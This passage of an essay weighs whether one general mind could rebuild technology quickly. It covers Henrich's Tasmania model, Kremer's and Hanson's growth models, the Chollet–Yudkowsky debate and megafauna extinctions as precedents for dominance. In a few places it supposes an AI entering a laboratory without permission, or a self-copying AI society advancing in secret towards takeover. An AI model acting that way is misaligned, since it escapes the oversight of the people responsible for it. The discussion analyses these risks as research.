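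His model assumes that in each generation N people try to learn a skill from whoever does it best. Most of them fall short. Let α be the gap between the expert's skill and the result that learners most commonly reach, and let β measure how widely the learners' results spread. A few learners, through luck or experiment, end up better than the expert. From one generation to the next, average skill then changes by

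−α + β(ε + ln N),

where ε is a constant of about 0.577 that comes from the lopsided bell curve (a Gumbel distribution) Henrich used for the learners' results.

The formula compares a gain with a loss. The best of N people stands about β ln N above the average, so everyone gains by copying that person rather than a typical one. But copies fall short of the original by α − βε on average. If the gain is larger, the skill improves over the generations, and if the loss is larger, it decays. The two balance when

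N = e^(α/β − ε).

A skill with α/β = 7 therefore survives in a group with more than about 620 learners. A harder skill, with α/β = 9, needs about 4,550. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the required number by about 2.7.

Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of contact. He allowed for the division of labour between men and women, left out children and older people, and arrived at about 800 people learning any one skill. On these figures, the easier of the two skills would keep improving and the harder one would decay. This fits the finding that Tasmanian stone tools got somewhat better while bone tools were disappearing.

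The model also explains why a lost skill might not come back. Gifted Tasmanians could have reinvented the barbed spear many times. But if the next generation copied it badly, and there were too few learners for one of them to make up the loss, the spear would have vanished again without leaving a trace. The model assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, so in the model the loss results from the Tasmanians' isolation. If the model is correct, a general mind is not enough to maintain a complex technology, let alone create one.

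But Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any real tool, so the ratios of 7 and 9 are only illustrations. He hoped experimental archaeologists would supply the measurements. His best support came from a comparison with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where the climate is even harsher and people hunted similar animals. The Fuegians had bows, nets, sewn clothing and proper canoes, and they made bone-tipped arrows in fourteen steps with seven different tools. This makes it hard to argue that such things weren't worth having in Tasmania. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had never lost touch with the larger groups to their north.

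### Does the size of the group matter?

If Henrich is right, larger groups should generally have more complex tools. Kline and Boyd (2010) tested this in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, using the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted both the tools and their working parts. In an example from the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counts as one unit, and a baited crab trap with a lever counts as sixteen. The larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones. Ten cases is a small sample, but islands suit the question because it is easier to tell who was in contact with whom.

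Laboratory experiments have given mixed results. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues found that larger groups were better at preserving and improving designs in a computer game. Nicolas Fay and colleagues reported the opposite in 2019, using paper planes. Their participants could study planes made by one, two or four people in the previous "generation" before building their own. Flight distances improved over the generations only among participants who learned from a single person's planes. Those with more people to learn from had access to better planes but did not benefit, perhaps because they had too much to take in. One critic replied that people outside the laboratory would pay attention mainly to the most skilled. A short paper-folding task is also very different from an apprenticeship in making canoes.

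The anthropologist Dwight Read re-examined the data from Tasmania, the Arctic and Oceania and rejected the theory in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012). A later paper, *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020), adds that the model requires implausibly high levels of skill. It argues instead that hunter-gatherers make more elaborate tools where a failed hunt would be more dangerous, because they need more efficient tools there.

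The most thorough criticism came from Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They first objected to the assumption that everyone copies the best performer, since children in many small societies seem to learn mainly from their parents. Simulations in which people copied only their parents, or copied whatever most others did, showed no link between group size and skill. Henrich had partly anticipated this objection. In his formula, if people sometimes copy their parents and otherwise copy the best performer, change is slower but the critical group size stays the same. This holds only if children lose no skill, on average, when they copy their parents. If they do lose some, the critical size goes up.

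Vaesen and colleagues also disputed what happened in Tasmania. They argued that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters and making bark canoes, all of which are harder. If the easiest skill disappeared and harder ones survived, a model in which the hardest skills go first is a poor explanation. Henrich, however, described the canoes as crude rafts that women pulled along while swimming, whereas Vaesen and colleagues called them seaworthy.

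They then looked for studies that had tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause, and found eight. Two supported Henrich's prediction. One was Kline and Boyd's. The other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* by Collard and colleagues, found larger toolkits in larger populations of farmers and herders. The remaining six found no effect of population after accounting for other factors, and most pointed to environmental risk. Larger societies also tend to have specialists, such as blacksmiths, who get more practice. This could produce a correlation between population and tools even without Henrich's mechanism.

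Henrich and several co-authors replied that the studies with negative results covered peoples in close contact with their neighbours but did not measure that contact. If so, the size of one band is a poor guide to how many people its members could learn from. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because hardly anyone recorded such contact at the time. Vaesen's group was not persuaded, and in *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016) called the Tasmanian effect a red herring.

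Some of the disagreement may come from grouping different kinds of society together. Collard, Buchanan and colleagues (2013) found in *Risk, mobility or population size?* that toolkits varied with environmental risk among hunter-gatherers in western North America. Population size seems to matter more among food producers. The Tasmanian case is too uncertain to support a general law. But the critics' alternatives do not help the cascade argument much, because no one in this dispute thinks that each generation works out its tools for itself, whether they believe risk, specialisation or population size explains why some peoples have more elaborate tools than others.

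### Chollet's case against the isolated mind

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, applied similar ideas to AI in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is situational, meaning that it exists only in relation to a body, an environment and a set of problems. In his view, people are currently limited by their environment rather than their brains, and most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools, computers and other people. He wrote that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape". He argued that an AI with a superhuman brain would also be limited by its environment, and that no single AI could do what it takes a civilisation to do.

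Yudkowsky went through the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He began with Chollet's claim that general intelligence does not exist. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky answered that the real world has patterns, unlike most of those possible problems.

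Yudkowsky illustrated this with a coin that may be biased. After h heads and t tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at (h + 1) / (h + t + 2), so four heads in a row give 5/6. This rule can learn any fixed bias, while a rule that always answers 73% works for only one kind of coin. A person can also notice that heads and tails are alternating, which Laplace's rule cannot detect. The person is therefore more general than Laplace's rule, and Laplace's rule is more general than the fixed guess, even though none of them can predict a fair coin. Yudkowsky is right about this, because the cascade argument requires a mind that can learn many of the subjects the actual world contains, not one that can cope with worlds that have no order.

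Chollet next argued that a brain develops only in the right surroundings. He mentioned children who grew up without human company and could not learn to speak afterwards, and he asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. Yudkowsky replied that evolution never had to produce children who could develop alone, because children always had people around them, so their inability to do so does not show that no mind could. He agreed that any mind needs some experience, but said it may not need much. If an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body, its need for experience would hardly matter.

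His example was AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only forerunner of AlphaZero. Within three days it was far better than any human, without having seen a single human game. This shows that a mind can surpass an inherited body of knowledge without first absorbing it. The example is less useful for estimating how long this would take in other fields, because AlphaGo Zero had the rules of the game from the start and could play millions of games on a computer, with a clear result at the end of each. Burke and Wills could only test nardoo by eating it and seeing what happened. Chollet's point still holds in a weaker form, because the amount of experience a mind needs, and how hard it is to get, will vary from one subject to another.

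Chollet also argued that if brainpower were what mattered, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they mostly don't. Yudkowsky replied that human brains differ very little compared with how much brains could differ. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. The best chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket did not mean that humans would fail too. Yudkowsky's reply seems correct, and Chollet's observation sets no upper limit for AI. But it does suggest that being moderately cleverer than one's colleagues brings only moderate gains, which matters if the first AI systems to surpass people do so only slightly.

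The argument about bottlenecks is harder to judge. Chollet wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, with computers to use but no new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that they would make progress perhaps fifty times faster, whereas computers a thousand times faster would speed up research at most fivefold. These are only intuitions, but if they are anywhere near right, brains are a very important bottleneck and Chollet's claim is false. But Yudkowsky's guess also implies that 95% of the possible speed-up would be lost because something other than thought would become the limit. So a mind's surroundings do constrain it, though perhaps much less than Chollet believed.

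Chollet argued that no individual human could build an AI alone, so no individual AI will build a better one. Yudkowsky pointed out that single programs already play chess and Go better than people who can draw on everything civilisation has learned about the games. He also mentioned a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online, with advice from four strong players. Groups of people often combine their abilities badly, and an AI with fast, direct access to its own tools might avoid much of that waste.

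These examples show that one agent can outdo a large group. They are weaker evidence about an agent that starts with nothing, because Kasparov had studied a game that other people had been analysing for centuries, and AlphaGo Zero ran on chips it had not made. Chollet's claim that human ability is largely stored outside the brain still describes people well, but he was wrong to infer that a different kind of mind could add little to what is already stored.

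Chollet held that civilisation has been improving itself for a long time and that its progress has been roughly linear. Yudkowsky replied that world output has grown exponentially, though he broadly agreed that recent science has not sped up. Their exchange does not settle whether progress has been linear, since that depends on the historical record of invention.

### One mind and any mind

People on both sides tend to confuse the conclusion that one mind, or a handful of minds, cannot rebuild a technology quickly with the conclusion that no mind could rebuild it at all. The case of Burke and Wills is fairly good evidence for the first, at least for human minds. It is no evidence for the second, because somebody once had to discover how to prepare nardoo without being told. The same is true of every other human technique, since human civilisation, as Yudkowsky remarked, taught itself and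 "didn't learn from aliens".

It did so with a great many people over many generations, and a clever individual can spoil what they achieved. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Washing and toasting remove enough of the poison to make the root taste safe, but what remains can still do serious harm over the years. Someone who relied on their own judgement, without a long tradition or some knowledge of chemistry to guide them, might well leave out steps that seemed pointless.

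A more capable mind could reduce the number of trials that such a discovery takes. Suppose that it takes a month to test whether one way of preparing nardoo is safe, and that there are fifty plausible ways. Testing them one after another would take more than four years. A mind that could rule out forty-five of them in advance would need at most five months, and less if it ran the tests side by side. So a sufficiently able mind might need far less time than a human population did, but some parts of the work, such as each individual test, would take just as long even if it thought a thousand times faster.

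The effect of lacking a technique also depends on how long the mind can keep going without it. A population that can feed itself will usually just progress more slowly, but the three hungry explorers couldn't do without the technique, because they would die before they could find a substitute. A machine that needs spare parts it can't yet make would be in much the same position as the explorers, however intelligent it was.

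The α and β in Henrich's formula describe how people learn from people, so the formula does not settle the matter for machines. Software can be copied exactly, which makes both terms zero, and the formula then gives no change. A population of identical programs, even one of only two, would not lose skills as the Tasmanians may have, but it would gain new ones only if the programs did their own research. Henrich left such research out for complex skills because he thought that ordinary people, on average, can't improve on what they inherit.

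Burke and Wills mostly lacked information. A few minutes of instruction, if they had asked for it and followed it, might have saved them from the nardoo, with no equipment beyond what the Yandruwandha used. An AI that has read what people have written down starts with much instruction of this kind, but not with the practical knowledge that nobody has recorded. Its position is closer to King's than to Burke's, since King survived by relying on people who already knew how to live there.

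## From foraging to industry

King could learn from the Yandruwandha, but humanity as a whole had no one to learn from. Human history is therefore the only completed example of general minds building a technological civilisation from almost nothing. It proves that this is possible but can take an extremely long time.

*Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes progress as extremely slow for almost all of the time that anatomically modern humans have existed. Farming, draft animals, metallurgy, writing and cities all appeared in the last 10,000 years or so. Some researchers think fully modern brains are only about 40,000 years old, but even then, tens of thousands of years passed with little progress. If brains hardly changed over this period, something else must explain why progress was so slow and then sped up.

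### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He started from the fact that the effort needed to invent something doesn't depend on how many people will use it. Once one person has invented the plough, every farmer can have one. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large should produce twice as many inventions.

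His model combines this with an older idea from Thomas Malthus, that the food supply limits population. Let A be the level of technology and p the population, and let the amount of land be fixed. Total output is A times p^α, where α is less than one, so income per person is

y = A p^(α − 1).

This falls as more people share the same land. Kremer assumed that population grows when income is above a certain level, ȳ, and shrinks when income is below it. The population therefore settles at

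p = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1 − α)).

If α is two-thirds, which he thought roughly right, doubling the level of technology eventually supports eight times as many people, each no richer than before. Meanwhile, those people improve the technology. If g is the research productivity of one person, A grows at the rate g p. Since population keeps pace with technology, the growth rate of population is

g p / (1 − α).

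So a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Each doubling in Kremer's model takes half as long as the one before, whereas the neutrons in Fermi's pile doubled at a steady interval. If nothing intervened, the population would become infinite on a definite date. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a similar curve in 1960 and calculated, presumably as a joke, that this would happen on Friday 13 November 2026.

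The population estimates Kremer used fit the general shape of the model fairly well. From 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, population grew by less than 0.00073% a year, a rate at which it would take more than 95,000 years to double. It then grew by 0.037% a year until the year 1, doubling about every 1,900 years, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600, doubling about every 950 years. By the 1960s it was growing by 2% a year, fast enough to double every 35 years.

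Population growth then stopped following this pattern. A population of four billion should double in about 24 years on Kremer's main fit, but growing from four to eight billion took nearly fifty. Kremer had expected such a slowdown, because once technology improves faster than the population can grow, incomes rise, and people with higher incomes tend to have smaller families.

Other work supports the Malthusian part of the model. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries whose land differed in productivity and found that, before industry, better technology and land made populations denser but not significantly richer. The economic historian Brad DeLong (2026) writes in his course notes, *WEEK 2*, that people became shorter, sicker and more unequal when they took up farming. A society's overall capability could therefore grow for thousands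 of years while the average person's life got no better.

The simple model assumes that technology grows at the same percentage rate however advanced it already is, as long as the population stays the same. The economist Charles Jones doubted this, because the number of people kept rising after the Second World War but productivity growth didn't speed up. Kremer therefore also considered a more general equation, in which the amount added to technology each year is

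g p^ψ A^φ.

The exponent φ measures how much existing technology helps with finding more. Kremer used modern growth rates and the older population figures to estimate φ at about 2/5 and ψ at about 6/5. With φ below one, existing inventions help, but not enough to maintain technology's percentage growth rate if the population stays constant. On these estimates, for growth to accelerate, inventions also had to support more inventors. The third step of the cascade argument, that each gain makes the next one easier, may therefore be true but too weak to produce acceleration by itself.

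### Five regions with no contact

A correlation between population and progress over time could have many causes. Kremer looked for better evidence in several parts of the world that were almost entirely cut off from one another around 10,000 BC, when rising seas at the end of the last ice age flooded land bridges. If these regions all began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more people and should have progressed faster.

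The table gives Kremer's figures for 1500, just after Columbus restored contact. The last column shows the densities the simple model predicts if its one free parameter is set to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population | People per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
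| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Old World was ahead, the Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, and mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers with more kinds of tools than the Tasmanians. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer pointed out that if progress had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of the four surviving regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24, and the chance for all five would be 1 in 120.

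The odds are weaker evidence than they seem, because larger landmasses tend to have other advantages too. They usually have more wild plant and animal species to domesticate, and the Old World was especially rich in them. People also reached the Americas much later than Eurasia. The model predicts less than a sixth of the actual population density in the Americas. It also needs a parameter about six times larger than the one that best fits the growth of world population over time. Kremer thought that poor data and his treatment of the world as a single unit might explain part of that gap.

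Ancient Britain is a smaller example. The sea separated it from the continent around 5500 BC, and it fell behind. Immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC, so Britain's small population did not have to invent either. For a society that is behind, contact with others can matter much more than the number of its own inventors.

### How good are the numbers?

Estimates of forager populations are uncertain because nobody took a census. Kremer's figures for dates before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology, and those for dates before 10,000 BC come from a single article published in 1960. DeLong's summary gives about 10,000 foragers 75,000 years ago, while Kremer's table implies well over two million people at that date. The two figures may not cover the same people, but they differ by a factor of more than 200.

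Much smaller errors can also matter. Suppose the world had 340 million people in the year 1 rather than the 170 million in Kremer's table. Average growth would then have been about 0.044% a year before that date and 0.03% a year from then to 1600, so growth would have slowed rather than doubled. Kremer rightly argued that random errors would tend to hide the relationship he was looking for, not create it. But the errors may not all be random, because historians may have filled gaps with figures that seemed plausible to them.

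*Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a forum discussion of a critique by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, shows how little the statistics can settle. One participant had fitted a model of this family and rejected Kremer's strict proportionality. He put the exponent for world output near 0.55 instead of 1, so each doubling of output would raise the growth rate by about 46% rather than 100%, and growth would still accelerate. He also complained that any curve fits the data if one merely draws it and calls the rest error. He thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might be no more informative than an informal argument.

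Climate may also help explain why farming began so late. People in several separate regions began farming within a few thousand years of the end of the ice age, when the weather became warmer and steadier. If farming was impractical before then, the long delay is weaker evidence of how quickly people have ideas. A cascade may have been possible only once the climate changed, much as Fermi's colleagues had to wait for pure uranium.

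### A sequence of growth modes

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fits a different curve to much the same data. It treats history as a few long periods, each with its own steady growth rate, separated by transitions to faster growth. Hanson used DeLong's estimates of world output, which rest largely on the population figures Kremer used, but replaced the oldest ones with estimates based partly on genetics.

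In Robin Hanson's preferred version of the model, output doubled every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, and every 909 years once farming dominated. The doubling time for industry is 6.3 years, a rate he thought the economy was still approaching, since the observed doubling time was about 15 years and his fit placed the midpoint of the transition in 2020. By these figures, farming and industry each grew well over a hundred times faster than the mode before. The change from hunting to farming was sharp, perhaps because the two compete for land and labour, while the change from farming to industry was gradual because each helped the other.

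Hanson suggested that the delays occurred because a new way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, a larger economy may have more chances to discover one. If he was right about a minimum size, each faster mode required an existing technological base, and even a very clever forager could not have started the industrial revolution because the economy was too small to support it.

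If the pattern continued, Hanson calculated, the next mode would have a doubling time of between one and three weeks and might well arrive within a century. He called such suggestions fantastic, though he thought earlier people would have said the same about farming and industry. The estimate relies on two or three past transitions. His model fitted the data better than a single accelerating curve, with an average error of 1.7% against 10%, but it also had more numbers to adjust. When he gave it only the data up to 1900, it predicted that world output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century. The actual figure was 37-fold. (A simpler version, with four growth rates added together, did much better and predicted 35-fold.)

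Recent growth fits neither account well. *Hyperbolic growth*, a short essay, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, the next 600, then 200 and 100, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. The doubling after that took 20 years, and the next was slower still. Under Hanson's model, the doubling time should have been moving towards six years, and under continuous acceleration it should have become even shorter. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson acknowledged that the data on foragers and early farmers are also poor, so least is known about the periods that might distinguish his model from its rivals.

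### Farming, writing and specialists

By the 2008 debate, Hanson had counted farming among the great events in history because it allowed the economy to grow much faster. Yudkowsky agreed that it was important but, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, doubted that a hundred times as many people had produced a hundred times as much useful thought, especially before writing and telephones. He thought farming mattered mostly because it led to writing and to specialists, whom food surpluses and cities could support. He suspected that one person who spends a lifetime on a subject adds more than a hundred farmers who occasionally wonder about it.

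This contradicts Kremer's simplest assumption, that each person's chance of inventing something stays the same. A rough test using Kremer's own population table gives about 590 billion person-years of human life between 300,000 BC and 10,000 BC, and about 750 billion between 10,000 BC and 1800. So although the age of foraging lasted far longer than the age of farming, people probably lived fewer total years in it. The small population therefore explains much of the delay.

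However, the population grew only fourfold in the first period and 225-fold in the second. In Kremer's simple model, equal numbers of person-years should multiply the population by equal factors. By that standard, farmers made about three times as much progress per person-year as foragers had, as one would expect if Yudkowsky was right about writing and specialists. But with DeLong's much smaller population figure for 75,000 years ago, foragers made much more progress per person-year than farmers. The finding about total experience is more robust, since fewer foragers would only strengthen it.

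Yudkowsky had a more basic objection to projecting growth curves onto AI. In their debate, he and Hanson disagreed about what had stayed constant in the past. In his view, advances in science and technology had led to further advances, while the human brain, which did most of the work of producing them, stayed the same. He called the brain a "protected" level because inventions improved what people knew and used but hardly changed the brain itself. An AI that could redesign itself would remove that protection. He thought a series of drugs that each added five IQ points might shorten the economy's doubling time to about seven years, but he saw no reason to expect a fully self-improving AI to follow any doubling time taken from history.

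Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was relying on a new and untested theory, while economists had spent decades checking theirs against many kinds of innovation. He estimated the chance that the historical pattern would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half. Their largest disagreement was about whether one AI, written by hand, would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the probability below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

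### Why nobody ran far ahead

Hanson argues against such a local takeoff by combining his points about small improvements and information leaks. The many people who improved farming and industry mostly never met, but they could see what their neighbours were doing and copy it. Common standards make copying easier, and when producers buy inputs from one another, the leader's gains also benefit its suppliers. So the whole economy could speed up enormously without any inventor or firm coming close to controlling it.

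Within connected regions, history seems to support him. No single workshop invented industry in secret and took over the world, and Engelbart's group did not do anything similar with computers. But the argument depends on information being able to spread. Where the sea prevented contact, as between the Old World and Australia, one population got thousands of years ahead of another. (What happened when they met depended on much besides technology.)

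An AI project might combine the two situations by reading nearly everything that other people publish while keeping its own discoveries secret, which no isolated region could do. But the secrecy would have to last, and it would give little advantage if progress still consisted of many modest improvements that outsiders could find themselves. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a summary published by a project that studies the future of AI, Hanson says he would change his mind if he saw examples of single, large innovations that greatly improve a system. Important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates would count, but he thinks the research points to several modest improvements instead.

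The historical record supports Hanson more on the number of contributors than on how long growth takes. But many contributors need not mean many parties. A company could run a million AI researchers, each making a small improvement, and keep all of the results. Outsiders would see one party rise suddenly, even though the company would work internally like Hanson's community of toolmakers.

### Intelligence and techne

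*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes "intelligence", the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", the more general ability to solve problems, including with the help of artefacts. The two are easily confused in this history. A modern surgeon with an operating theatre has far more techne than an ancient healer, though probably not much more intelligence. Human techne has grown enormously in historical time, while human intelligence has changed little.

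Jebari and Lundborg add that techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does, and infer that machines would take a long time to overtake it. With such wide variation, a machine might surpass a person with a notebook years before it surpassed a well-equipped laboratory. They conclude that human organisations could keep AI under control.

The distinction is useful, but the inference also assumes that the machine's techne grows slowly. If it grows quickly, the machine can cross even a wide range in a short time. People sometimes gain a great deal of techne in a day, for example by starting a job at a firm with excellent equipment that they don't have to build themselves. An AI that gets access to such a firm's laboratory, with or without permission, might also skip much of the distance. The argument for a prolonged transition is considerably stronger if the AI has to make its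 own instruments or if the laboratory's owners can keep it out.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks even this gives the mind too special a place. He sees the brain as one tool among many, and intelligence as itself a collection of tools. In his view, humans got ahead of other animals through a combination of tools, including hands, vocal cords, upright walking and a brain that could acquire culture. Advances in one field then led to advances in others. Better materials, for instance, made it possible to use more energy, which led to better knowledge and even better materials.

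For this reason he doesn't expect machines that build machines to be a radical break. The latest tools have always helped to make the next ones. He borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam, who wrote in 2010 about the chipmaker Intel. Intel designs processors on computers, and faster processors allow more detailed simulations and better design software, which help it design the next generation. This feedback loop includes many calculations that no unaided person could do, yet companies like Intel tend to grow more slowly as they get larger.

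Vinding argues that hardware production and energy would soon become the bottlenecks if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on better software. To remove those bottlenecks, the agents would need to advance the whole economy. He therefore asks whether the economy can explode, rather than whether intelligence can.

The Intel example is weaker than it looks, because the human engineers in the loop did not think any faster with each new chip. They still had to decide what to simulate and how to interpret the results. If they were the slowest part, the example shows only that speeding up the other parts brings limited gains. If fabrication plants were the slowest part, Vinding is right that better engineers would not have helped much. Naam's account of the company does not establish which was slowest. But it is hard to deny Vinding's general point that a cascade that begins in software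 must at some stage involve mines and power stations if it is to become a civilisation.

### Were the great leaps social?

James Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also reject the idea of a single mind that improves itself, and hold that every earlier "intelligence explosion" came from a new way of thinking together rather than from better individual brains. Among primates, intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language let knowledge accumulate without each person having to rediscover it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved some of that knowledge into institutions that outlasted their members. A Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding, or needing to understand, what the whole system did for the economy.

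In their view, AI will continue this series. Language models learn from the accumulated writing of human societies. Evans and colleagues also report that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, often work through hard problems as a kind of debate between different perspectives, although nobody trained them specifically to do so. They found that strengthening this pattern improves accuracy. AI agents can now also copy themselves, divide a task among the copies, and combine the results. The paper concludes that the next explosion will come from interactions among billions of people and even more AI agents, and that it will grow like a city.

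As history, this is persuasive for writing and bureaucracy, which did not need new brains. It is less persuasive for primates, because the research that links intelligence to group size does so through brain size. Species that live in larger groups have a larger neocortex, so the social change came with a change in the brain. The forecast is also less reassuring than the paper suggests. If copies of one system can form a society of their own, intelligence may well be social without including humans, and that society could be housed in a single organisation's data centre.

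### Human limits and physical limits

Proponents of the cascade argument can reply that civilisation may have taken 300,000 years because humans had short lives, slow methods of teaching, a small population and no older civilisation to copy. If so, the delay reflects human limitations, and we can infer little from it about general intelligence itself.

The person-year figures suggest that population was a large part of it. There were too few foragers to have many ideas, and scattered bands could easily lose the ones they had, as may have happened in Tasmania. An AI could start with as many copies as its operators' computers can run, and its numbers could then grow much faster than a human population. Even with unlimited food, people need most of two decades to raise a child and teach it a trade, which is why population eventually fell behind technology in Kremer's model. Copying a trained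 program takes minutes. Growth would still be limited, because each extra copy needs chips and electricity, much as each extra farmer needed land.

Short lives and slow teaching seem to be the clearest examples of human limits that AI would not share, since a copy of a program keeps everything the original learned. AI would also have a civilisation to copy. Britain got farming from abroad within about 1,500 years of being cut off, while the species had needed hundreds of thousands of years to invent it. But the immigrants who introduced farming to Britain brought seeds, animals and experience as well as information, so a program that has read every book on agriculture has only part of what they brought.

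Other limits would apply to an AI however intelligent it was. Ore has to be mined, furnaces need fuel, concrete takes time to set, and an experiment on a crop takes a growing season. These limits mattered less to foragers, whose flint and wood were usually close at hand, than to the people who built railways and steelworks. An AI would therefore escape the causes of delay that mattered most in the longest and slowest part of history, but not those that became more important as technology advanced.

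Economies that industrialised late show roughly how fast people can grow an economy by copying existing technology. South Korea and China could take most of the technology they needed from abroad, and at their fastest their output still took around seven years to double. Some of that time went on schooling workers and reforming institutions, which an AI might largely avoid. The rest went on building power stations, ports and factories, and better instructions would have shortened that work only by a limited amount.

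## From technology to dominance

South Korea caught up with richer countries without displacing them, but in other cases an advantage has led to extinction, as with mammoths and moas, or to conquest, as when a few hundred Spaniards brought down the two largest states in the Americas. The last step of the cascade argument is that a technological advantage leads to this kind of dominance. Human relations with other species and with other humans give some idea of when that happens.

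### The loss of the large animals

Fifty thousand years ago, very large animals lived on every continent except Antarctica. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (2024), list 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived. The 46 that died out included mammoths, giant ground sloths and the giant marsupial *Diprotodon*. Very few species of plants, small animals and sea creatures died out over the same period, and no other extinction in the past 66 million years was so biased towards large animals.

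Researchers have argued for more than 200 years about what caused the extinction of so many large animals. The two serious candidates are modern humans and the climate swings of the last ice age. Svenning and colleagues attribute the extinctions to humans, largely because several earlier ice ages had climate swings at least as severe, and none of them caused extinctions concentrated among large animals. Elephants or their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million before they disappeared.

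The dates of the extinctions also fit the spread of people better than changes in climate. Most of the Australian losses came between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. Those in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago, and New Zealand's moas lasted until about 600 years ago, not long after the first settlers landed. Africa and South America went through similar changes in climate, but South America lost far more species.

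Large mammals breed slowly, so hunters could have driven them towards extinction by killing only a small share each year. Suppose a mammoth population can grow by at most 5% a year and hunters kill 6%. The population then shrinks by about 1% a year, halves every 70 years or so, and falls to a thousandth of its original size in about 700 years. A deer population that can grow by 30% a year would easily survive the same hunting. These rates are only illustrative. The hunters might not intend the decline or even notice it within their lifetimes.

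The evidence that humans caused the extinctions has gaps. Archaeologists have found no sites in Australia where people clearly killed these animals. People and large animals also coexisted for a long time in many places. South American kill sites span about 10,000 years, so Svenning and colleagues reject the older "blitzkrieg" theory, in which hunters spread through a continent and killed off its large animals almost at once.

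Specialists still disagree about what caused the extinctions. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025), a systematic review of 360 papers, found that 23% named humans as the main cause, 23% named climate and 20% named a mixture. Most of the others gave no main cause. Papers in ecology journals named humans more often than climate (36% to 17%), while those in journals of Quaternary science, which studies the ice ages, named climate more often (31% to 15%). The great majority of global studies and nearly all studies of islands attributed the extinctions to humans, while studies of Eurasia and the Arctic more often attributed them to climate.

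A count of papers does not measure the strength of the evidence. Someone who studies one valley in Siberia will usually find some change in climate near the date of an extinction, but evidence from that valley can't show that similar changes did little harm elsewhere. The human explanation seems clearly right for islands and probably right for most of the global pattern, though climate may well have contributed to the extinction of some northern species.

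If so, people became dominant over large animals with little technology. They had spears, fire and traps and could hunt in groups, but they had no farming, metal or writing. The African exception suggests that suddenness mattered too. African animals had lived with human ancestors for millions of years while those ancestors slowly became better hunters. Svenning and colleagues think this gave the animals time to adapt, although it is unclear how they did so. Animals in Australia and the Americas had no such time before they met skilled hunters. Diseases may also have kept human numbers lower in Africa.

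### What people displaced and what they did not

A count of extinct species gives little indication of how much of the living world people have taken over. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimated the total weight of carbon in each major group of organisms. *The global biomass of wild mammals*, a 2023 study from the same research group, revised the figures for mammals and gave them as live weight.

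| Group | Bar-On and colleagues, billion tonnes of carbon | *The global biomass of wild mammals*, million tonnes live weight |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock | 0.1 | 630 |
| Humans | 0.06 | 390 |
| Wild marine mammals | 0.004 | 40 |
| Wild land mammals | 0.003 | 20 |

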